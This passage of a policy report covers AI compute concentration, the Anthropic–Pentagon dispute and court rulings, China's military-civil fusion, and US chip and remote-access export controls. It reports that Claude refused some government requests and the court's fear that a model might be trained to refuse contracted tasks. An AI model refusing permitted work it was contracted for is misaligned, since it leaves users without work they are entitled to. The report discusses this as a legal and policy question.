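Concentrated ownership makes compute easier to protect in some ways. A government that wants security standards for 71% of the world's AI compute has to deal with only five companies, all American. Large owners can afford specialist security teams, and one large campus is easier to guard than a hundred small ones. The harder cases are in the remaining quarter or so, where some owners are unknown.

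But a single failure does more damage when compute is concentrated. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, about 40% of the compute Anthropic used. A fire or successful attack there would have crippled the company and affected any government relying on its models. SpaceXAI had nearly 90% of its compute at two sites near Memphis. Data centres in different places face a similar risk if they use the same technology. An attacker who found a flaw in the software that controls Nvidia's chips might be able to use it against most of the world's large data centres, whoever owned them.

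Taiwan is the largest single point of failure in the supply of AI chips. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so if deliveries of new chips had stopped that January, the stock would have ended the year at a third of its actual size. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in the overall semiconductor supply. But America is probably more exposed for AI chips, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon depend on Taiwan's TSMC, while Huawei relies on China's SMIC. American companies would therefore lose far more new AI compute in a blockade of Taiwan than Chinese companies would.

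## How do armed forces and companies get access to each other's compute, data and laboratories?

Private companies own most American compute, so the US armed forces get much of their compute, and all of the leading commercial models, by contract. Companies want some things that only a government has, including classified data, records of real combat, and weapons laboratories whose scientists have unpublished knowledge. A government also issues the security clearances that companies need for secret work, and it has some power to compel a company that refuses to cooperate.

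Bego expects armed forces and AI companies to become more dependent on each other. After the Cold War they mostly worked separately, because governments struggled to compete with commercial investors, their purchasing procedures were slow and opaque, and much of the public disliked technology companies working for the military. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed many planners' minds, because cheap commercial technology proved useful there. Governments have since made it easier for technology companies to bid for defence work.

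### Renting a classified cloud

The Pentagon awarded its main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, in December 2022. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete under it for orders worth up to $9 billion in total, at every classification level from unclassified to top secret. For the most secret work, a company has to employ staff with security clearances and connect its separate classified data centres to closed government networks.

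A commercial model needs its own approvals before it can run on such a cloud. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes the process for Anthropic's model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Claude Gov, a version for national security users, since March 2025. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department's chief AI office signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years, and it made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

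Anthropic hands the finished model to the department or to a main contractor. The cloud provider and the department then test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Once the model is in use, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov includes software that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything. Each update is a new model that has to pass the same tests.

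The military therefore gets most of the practical benefits of having the weights. The company can still influence how the model is used by writing limits into the contract, though it has no technical way to enforce them, and by training the model, before handing it over, to refuse certain requests. Both became important in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### The weapons laboratories and the Genesis Mission

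Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories do most of the scientific work on US nuclear weapons. The government owns them, and contractors run them for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. After the United States halted explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the laboratories came to rely on simulations, which they check against records of more than a thousand earlier tests.

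Livermore's El Capitan became the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in November 2024, at 1.74 quintillion 64-bit operations per second. Matching that would take at least 26,000 H100s running at their theoretical peak. El Capitan is less impressive for AI, because each of its 44,544 AMD processors has about the same 8-bit speed as an H100, giving the whole system roughly a sixth of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1.

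AI companies therefore have little reason to want the laboratories' chips, and the laboratories' expertise is more valuable to them. NNSA specialists have tested Anthropic's models since 2024 for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The company couldn't do this properly by itself, because recognising the most dangerous answers takes classified knowledge. The laboratories want the models in return. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists from all three laboratories.

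The Genesis Mission is meant to make such exchanges routine. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The department is to combine the supercomputers of its 17 national laboratories with federal scientific data and AI models in a single platform for researchers. The laboratories take part by default, and other federal agencies can contribute data and computing. Companies and universities can join through research partnerships or agreements to use particular facilities. The order requires the department to vet outside users, make them comply with classification and export rules, and settle who will own any inventions.

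In December 2025 the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The memoranda state an intention to work together but don't give anyone access to a classified laboratory. The laboratories can also turn away foreign researchers, including those from allied countries.

Being on the list gave Anthropic little protection. Just over two months later, after Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, the Energy Department ordered an end to its use and the NNSA issued stop-work orders.

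### What the Defense Production Act would allow

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, has long let the US president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them before other customers' orders. It has also let the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

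The Act works fairly well for a shortage of chips or cloud capacity. A priority order could require Nvidia to supply the Pentagon first, or Amazon to run the Pentagon's computing jobs before those of commercial customers. But it couldn't produce the cleared, liquid-cooled buildings that the spy agencies lacked. Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report very large training runs, a requirement that Trump revoked in 2025.

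Forcing a company to supply a model without restrictions would be much harder to justify under the Act. A priority order moves a customer up the queue for something the company already sells. If the customer wants the model without its usage policy, or wants it retrained to stop refusing requests, the company can argue that this is a different product. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders have traditionally let a supplier decline if the buyer rejects its regular terms of sale or asks for something it doesn't supply. Government lawyers could answer that the Act covers anyone capable of doing the work, which clearly includes Anthropic.

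Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026. He took a different measure against the company instead, so the lawsuits that followed did not settle the question.

### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The existing terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the remaining limits but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

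Anthropic gave partly technical reasons for its limits on Claude's use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake would cause. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered too little protection. The company said that dropping the limits would also contradict its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

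The Pentagon's main reason was that elected leaders and their officers should decide, within the law, how the United States fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A military planner would understandably dislike that. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

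Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the department on similar grounds. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about the uses themselves than their rhetoric suggested. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the department little at first. But the Pentagon would have had to accept a company's interpretation of the limits. Without those terms, Anthropic would have had to trust the government's reading of the law, which can change.

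On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close".

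### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
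| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic and had no evidence of likely sabotage | The law does not require the supplier to have a bad motive |
| Position on 20 November 2026 | Designation set aside | Designation in force, request for a rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic had the access to do this. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque,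 and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

Lin pointed out that the government's actions were inconsistent. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, days before Hegseth declared it a danger. Officials also kept discussing work with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. But Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

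The appeals court applied a different law and reached the opposite result. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The judges also cited earlier occasions when Claude had refused government requests.

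Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's fear is not very plausible for a model already in use, because Anthropic can't access it. It is more plausible for the next version, which the company will train as it likes. The Pentagon tests each version and can reject one that refuses too much, but tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in an unforeseen wartime situation. That could happen with any supplier's model, though, and Anthropic had at least stated its limits openly. The refusals in the court record are poor evidence of a threat to the military. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial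 version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards, and that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if the government could punish them for it. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had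 not decided by 20 November. Samuel Morse thought a rehearing likely in a Lawfare article that day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), which points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but civilian agencies can still buy it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". He also claimed that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two limits described in the August ruling. If weapons suppliers really couldn't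 use Claude, the department's case would be stronger.

The dispute is a mixed result for an owner that wants to restrict military use. Anthropic's limits stayed in its contracts, and the government never forced it to supply an unrestricted model. But the military still used Claude in the Iran war, for purposes the terms allowed. The Pentagon also turned to competitors, so one company's refusal denies the armed forces very little unless the others refuse too. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

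Refusing was also risky for the company. The Pentagon's own agreement was worth at most $200 million, a small sum for a business that investors valued at almost $2 trillion in November. But Anthropic gave the district court unrebutted evidence that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because defence contractors would leave. A government that buys little from a company can still put a lot of pressure on it by threatening its sales to other government suppliers.

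### Military-civil fusion in China

China's leaders have tried to remove the boundary that Anthropic was defending. In the mid-2010s, Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy for developing technology, infrastructure and skills that serve both the economy and the PLA. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council applied the strategy to AI and told civilian and military researchers to share their resources. A 2010 defence mobilisation law also allowed the state to requisition civilian property in an emergency. However, the strategy is an aim, and Chinese companies and officials don't always do what Beijing wants.

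Most evidence of what the PLA obtains comes from procurement notices, because it publishes some of its tenders and contract awards. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) combines such notices with company data to check whether the builders of Chinese AI data centres have military links. Strider sells intelligence about foreign companies, and SCSP is a non-profit that campaigns for American competitiveness in technology.

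Strider and SCSP identified 207 data centres, about half operating and half only announced. They also identified 318 organisations that own them, run them or supply them with technology: 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. Adding the companies' direct parents brought the total to 856 organisations. Strider and SCSP then screened all 856 and found that 88 had at least one of the following kinds of link.

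| Type of link | What counts | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Being a registered PLA supplier, or on the US government's list of "Chinese military companies" | 59 |
| Defence industry | For example, selling to or buying from a state-owned arms conglomerate | 53 |
| Restricted | Being an owner, subsidiary, supplier or customer of an organisation under US restrictions | 29 |

The three figures add up to 141, so many of the 88 have more than one kind of link.

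None of these links proves that the PLA used a data centre. A company can register as a supplier without selling anything, or sell the PLA something unrelated to AI. A parent company's link counts even if the subsidiary that runs the data centre has none. By a similar standard, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would have military links because they sell cloud services to the Pentagon, but that doesn't mean the US military uses every data centre they own.

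Strider and SCSP also screened more than 2,000 companies that had registered AI products with China's internet regulator, including makers of photo editors and virtual avatars. They found links for 208, or about 10%, roughly the same share as among data-centre entities. At least by this measure, data-centre builders don't seem much closer to the military than the rest of China's AI industry.

The figure could also be too low. The PLA keeps some purchases secret, and Strider and SCSP traced ownership only one level up. They counted organisations rather than chips, so the 88 entities might control far more than a tenth of the compute. They offer their sources only on request, which makes the individual links hard to check.

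Individual cases are more informative, but they also usually fall short of proof. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which opened in 2022, advertises "smart military" services such as drone development and image analysis for combat. This is good evidence that its operators want military customers, but not that they have any. Zhipu, a leading developer of language models, is a registered PLA supplier and appears in military procurement records. The US government restricted exports to it in January 2025. Even so, Strider and SCSP found no direct evidence that its models have been used for military purposes.

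The clearest cases involve specialised military software. Yuanting, a company in Xiamen, sells a platform called Tianji for planning strikes and missile defence, and lists 14 senior PLA and Central Military Commission organisations among its clients. One of the models Tianji uses is American. Huaru Technology has linked its combat simulation software to DeepSeek's model. The PLA temporarily barred Huaru from bidding because of collusion and false documents, which suggests that military buyers in China also have ordinary procurement problems. Neither company necessarily needed permission to use these models, since many good ones are open-weight. The PLA can get an open-weight model without military-civil fusion, but it needs data from its own operations to make the model useful in war.

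### Combat records and personal data

Ukraine has been recording a major war since 2022, while China has not fought one since 1979. The Ukrainian system OCHI, which collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered two million hours of footage by December 2024, according to its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev. Such footage shows camouflaged vehicles, smoke, jamming and the results of real strikes, which are hard to reproduce on a test range. Developers can use it to train models that recognise targets or guide a drone after it loses its radio link.

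Ukraine uses its combat data to bargain with allies and companies. Its defence-technology cluster, Brave1, works with Palantir to let developers train and test models on the data in a secure environment. Developers get data they couldn't buy elsewhere, and Ukraine gets better weapons and suppliers with a stake in its defence. A state that shares data this way can keep the raw footage and let companies take away only trained models. The data becomes less useful over time because Russia and Ukraine keep changing their drones and jammers. A model trained on tanks in Ukrainian fields may also perform poorly against ships in the Pacific.

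Civilian data can have military uses too. Phone locations can reveal who works at a base and when a unit leaves it, and health and financial records help foreign intelligence services find people they could blackmail. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limited the sensitive data that Americans could pass to "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) or to people and companies under their control.

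The rule covered six kinds of personal data once a transaction exceeded a certain size. It applied, for example, to genomic data on more than 100 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. It applied even if names were removed or the data was encrypted, since a capable adversary may be able to reverse either step. There was no minimum size for location data from listed government sites, or for data marketed as being about current or recent government staff, including the military.

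The rule banned data brokers from selling such data to the six countries. Employment, investment and supplier contracts were allowed if the American company followed security requirements that kept the data out of reach. When an American company sold data to a buyer in any other foreign country, the contract had to forbid resale to any of the six. But the rule covered only business deals, and a foreign state can also steal the data. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

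## How do the controls on chips and rented computing power work?

US chip controls began as limits on hardware exports. Chip designers and their customers found legal ways around several versions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the rules each time. The latest version, in force since 19 November 2026, also covers what happens to a chip after it arrives abroad, including who rents it.

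### Gaps and repairs since 2022

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept most of their speed for AI work. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the link-speed test with a measure of total processing performance (TPP). The main threshold was 4,800 TPP, just below the A100's 4,992. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory, which suits it to inference. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 but relented that summer.

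The 2023 rule also stopped Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, by requiring a licence for exports to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not state whether the licence requirement covered chips that a foreign data centre bought and rented to a Chinese company (National Law Review, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

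In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chip exports worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. A customer could have received chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. The rule also created the first US export control written specifically for AI model weights. American companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

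This left companies unsure which older duties still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed some of BIS's earlier guidance. The Commerce Department tried to close some of the gaps with new guidance on 31 May 2026, but guidance explains how an agency interprets its existing rules and can't add a licence requirement by itself. Even so, when reporters asked about the department's move to close "regulatory loopholes", China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

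The November rule formally repealed most of the 2025 Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Companies therefore face fewer specific restrictions on sending trained weights abroad than that rule would have imposed, but more on renting out the chips.

### What a licence for the H200 required

In January 2026, between these attempts to tighten the rules, BIS loosened them for some chips. Its default had been to refuse licences to sell these chips to China, but it now said it would consider each application on its merits. The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 (15,832 TPP) qualifies easily and AMD's MI325X (20,919) narrowly, but Nvidia's newer B200 (about 36,000) does not.

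Under Federal Register (2026), a product's total shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to customers for use in the United States. Shipping three million H200s to China, the Council on Foreign Relations' example, would therefore have required shipping six million to American customers. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have had a limit of zero. Sellers also had to show that the exports would not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers needed.

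According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States also had to verify each product's performance and security. The Federal Register text requires this verification for every shipment before export. The Chinese buyer needed know-your-customer checks to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. These checks establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. BIS's existing bans on military users and uses still applied.

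The conditions on sellers are much easier to enforce than the conditions on users. A laboratory can confirm before export that a chip is the approved model, and BIS can compare a company's Chinese and American shipments. But once the chips are in China, the buyer screens users, and the Chinese government wants civilian and military organisations to share resources. A buyer that lets a PLA institute log in has little reason to report it, and American inspectors are unlikely to find out.

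### Who needs a licence under the November rule

BIS issued the November rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the BIS announcement (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that before. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The announcement came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

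Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports BIS's concern that rented compute could speed up work on weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, but this changes only the name, and the technical thresholds for controlled chips stay the same.

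Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or passes it on abroad, now needs a licence if they know it is going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid this requirement by choosing not to find out for certain. BIS decides applications case by case.

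The 12 million TPP threshold applies only to the compute that restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at a site that has 10,000, the total is 500 × 15,832 = 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If it rents another 500 at a second site linked to the first, the total rises to 15.8 million TPP and the rule applies. It takes 758 H100s to reach the threshold, but only 334 of the newer B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks.

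Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as one system. A digital connection is enough. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add together the compute it provides to separate restricted companies. An operator that provides 500 chips each to two unrelated Chinese firms might therefore exceed the threshold or stay below it, depending on how BIS interprets the rule.

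### What 757 chips are good for

The threshold is very low compared with what large developers use. In guidance from May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 6,900 H100s on Epoch AI's estimate of the power each one needs. By the same estimate, 757 H100s need only about 1.1 megawatts. Running at 30% of their peak speed, those 757 chips would take roughly 70 years to train a model like Grok 4.

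They would be much more useful for inference. By the earlier arithmetic, 330 H100s could run ten thousand agents under favourable assumptions, and US forces' reported use of agents in the Iran war equalled the output of about seven H100s. A threshold aimed at large-scale training therefore allows many military uses. BIS's separate restrictions on military customers may still forbid such a rental, but they only help if somebody knows who the customer is.

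A restricted company could also rent 500 chips from each of 20 operators with unconnected data centres, giving it 10,000 chips without any operator exceeding the threshold. This would be a bad way to train a large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly. But separate copies of a finished model can run in separate places with little loss.

American data centres are a larger gap. The rule covers exports and later transfers abroad, not chips that stay in the United States. National Law Review concludes that it does not reach computing power rented from a facility in the United States. A customer renting there gets the same computing power as it would in Malaysia, but BIS may see less danger because American investigators can easily reach the building, the operator and the records.

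### Checking the customer's customer

A chip seller can't judge who uses a data centre without the operator's help, so the rule requires sellers to obtain information about the operator's know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use, and the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

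The checks extend beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's explanation of the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. The last category could be very broad. It might include a developer in Singapore that rents compute from a Malaysian data centre and sells access to its chatbot in China. The data centre might not know where the developer's customers are, so its contracts will need to require the developer to tell it.

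These duties address one of the most common forms of covert capture, in which a small firm rents chips for a client it doesn't name. They make it risky for the seller not to know who the client is, which is sensible because a seller normally has no financial reason to ask. But a determined customer can lie about its ownership to two companies as easily as to one, so the rule should work better against operators who avoid finding out who their customers are than against customers who forge documents.

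### Chips that are already abroad

A data centre operator may need a licence even if it bought all its chips lawfully and had no part in the original export. Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents 800 H100s to a local bank, the bank leaves, and a Chinese company takes its place. The chips stay in the same racks, but BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs authorisation. Sellers must warn buyers about this rule when they ship chips without a licence.

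Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that operators can't avoid the rule by buying foreign-made servers. Export rules often exempt foreign products if controlled American parts make up only a small proportion of them. That exemption doesn't apply here if the company knows that restricted customers will use the server in a forbidden way.

Data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of compute to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027. The licence must be granted by then, not just applied for, so operators depend on how fast BIS works. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though it presumably means the 12 million threshold. It also doesn't specify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing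 without a licence. The only stated risk is "future export restrictions", which could still be a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A commercial recommender system ranks or suggests products and content, as TikTok's video feed does. A data centre can provide a Chinese company with unlimited compute for such systems without a licence, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption covers only systems that do nothing beyond ranking or suggesting, and it excludes any that generate new content. ByteDance could therefore rent 20,000 H100s in Malaysia to choose videos for TikTok users, but it would need a licence to run a chatbot on them.

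This lets Chinese internet companies and the operators that rent them chips keep a large business with little obvious military value. It is also the easiest part of the rule to use as cover for other work, because the same H100s can rank videos by day and train a language model at night, and a report to BIS describes what the customer intends to do. Operators could compare that description with how the chips are used, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy and constantly exchanging data for weeks. But recommender systems also need training, so the difference may not be obvious.

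### Licences for five countries

Advanced chips going to or within Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now also need a licence whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. BIS will take into account how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials. Holland & Knight also describes a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

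Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need a destination licence for the five countries if their supplier reports to BIS every month. The reports include the parties and their owners, the destination, the quantity of chips and their TPP (National Law Review, 2026). Microsoft could therefore expand a data centre in Malaysia without a destination licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one for the same chips. The 12 million threshold still applies to Microsoft's Chinese customers.

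The exemption makes American companies more attractive as suppliers of rented computing power in the countries where BIS is most worried. Garekar (2026) warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom. Singapore's government was studying the details when the rule came out.

The rule also deals with chips that Chinese companies design themselves and have made abroad. A foreign factory must presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and therefore controlled, unless it can show otherwise. The rule removes two ways of showing this when the designer or its parent is in China, certain other countries of concern or one of the five countries. BIS then generally has to approve or authorise the designer. Without these limits, a Chinese company unable to buy Nvidia's chips could order comparable ones of its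 own design from TSMC.

### Did the duty already exist?

BIS claims that many earlier rentals were illegal, based on the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule. In its view, a chip is for a Chinese company if that company remotely uses more than half of the data centre's compute. This older test still applies alongside the new threshold, and the two can give different results. The table shows what happens when one Chinese company rents H100s from a foreign operator.

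| Chips the company rents | TPP | New threshold | Older test, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 10,000 at one site | 7.9 million | Below | Not met |
| 500 of 10,000 at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million | Above | Not met |
| 500 of 600 at one site | 7.9 million | Below | Met |
| 5,000 of 8,000 at one site | 79 million | Above | Met |

Earlier in November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia seems to have based this on something like the older test. An operator with 10,000 H100s could have followed that advice and rented 4,900 of them to a Chinese company, more than six times the new limit.

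BIS's reading of "for an entity" is possible. If a company builds a data centre because one Chinese customer has promised to rent all of it, it has arguably bought the chips for that customer. But BIS did not explain the more-than-half test to the industry in 2023, and companies built a business on the opposite reading. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable. A court might well refuse to uphold a penalty if a company had no fair warning of the duty.

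BIS nevertheless advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. A company that does so concedes that BIS's interpretation is right, while one that stays silent risks a heavier penalty if that interpretation is upheld.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these. In earlier advice quoted by WilmerHale, BIS said that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations, because the provider sends the user nothing that the regulations control.

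BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly extend export controls to remote access. Its support suggests that BIS doubted whether it already had the power to control remote access. Michael Lawler, the Republican who introduced the bill in the House, told Congress that physical export controls don't apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

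The November rule partly avoided the problem by requiring a licence for the chip instead of the rental. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with a product, so BIS has a fairly strong case for refusing to let Nvidia ship new chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies. Its case is weaker for chips installed years ago. It can point to its regulations, which have long counted a change of use within a country as a transfer. But cloud companies reassign chips between customers all day, and treating a reassignment as a transfer comes close to regulating the service itself.

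A court may not settle this soon. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger would probably have to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Companies that need licences from BIS also have good reason not to sue it.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, although companies already have to comply. Morrison Foerster urges industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up compute across sites. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), published on 1 December, mentions neither an amendment nor a court challenge. Senators are considering further proposals on licence reviews, chip tracking and closer alignment with allies' controls.

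The president may prefer to loosen the controls instead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that, in the week of the announcement, Trump suggested Chinese customers might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer models have surpassed them.

### China's own controls

China has also restricted purchases of American chips, partly to secure customers for its own chipmakers. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and that autumn the government reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. A fall in Chinese purchases after a new US rule may therefore be partly due to Beijing's policy.

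China's stronger leverage is over materials. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Armed forces need gallium for radar, germanium for infrared sights and antimony for ammunition, so the ban threatened arms makers more directly than AI companies. China later suspended the ban. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported in November 2026 that the suspension would expire later that month, though the two countries had extended their wider tariff truce to 10 January 2027.

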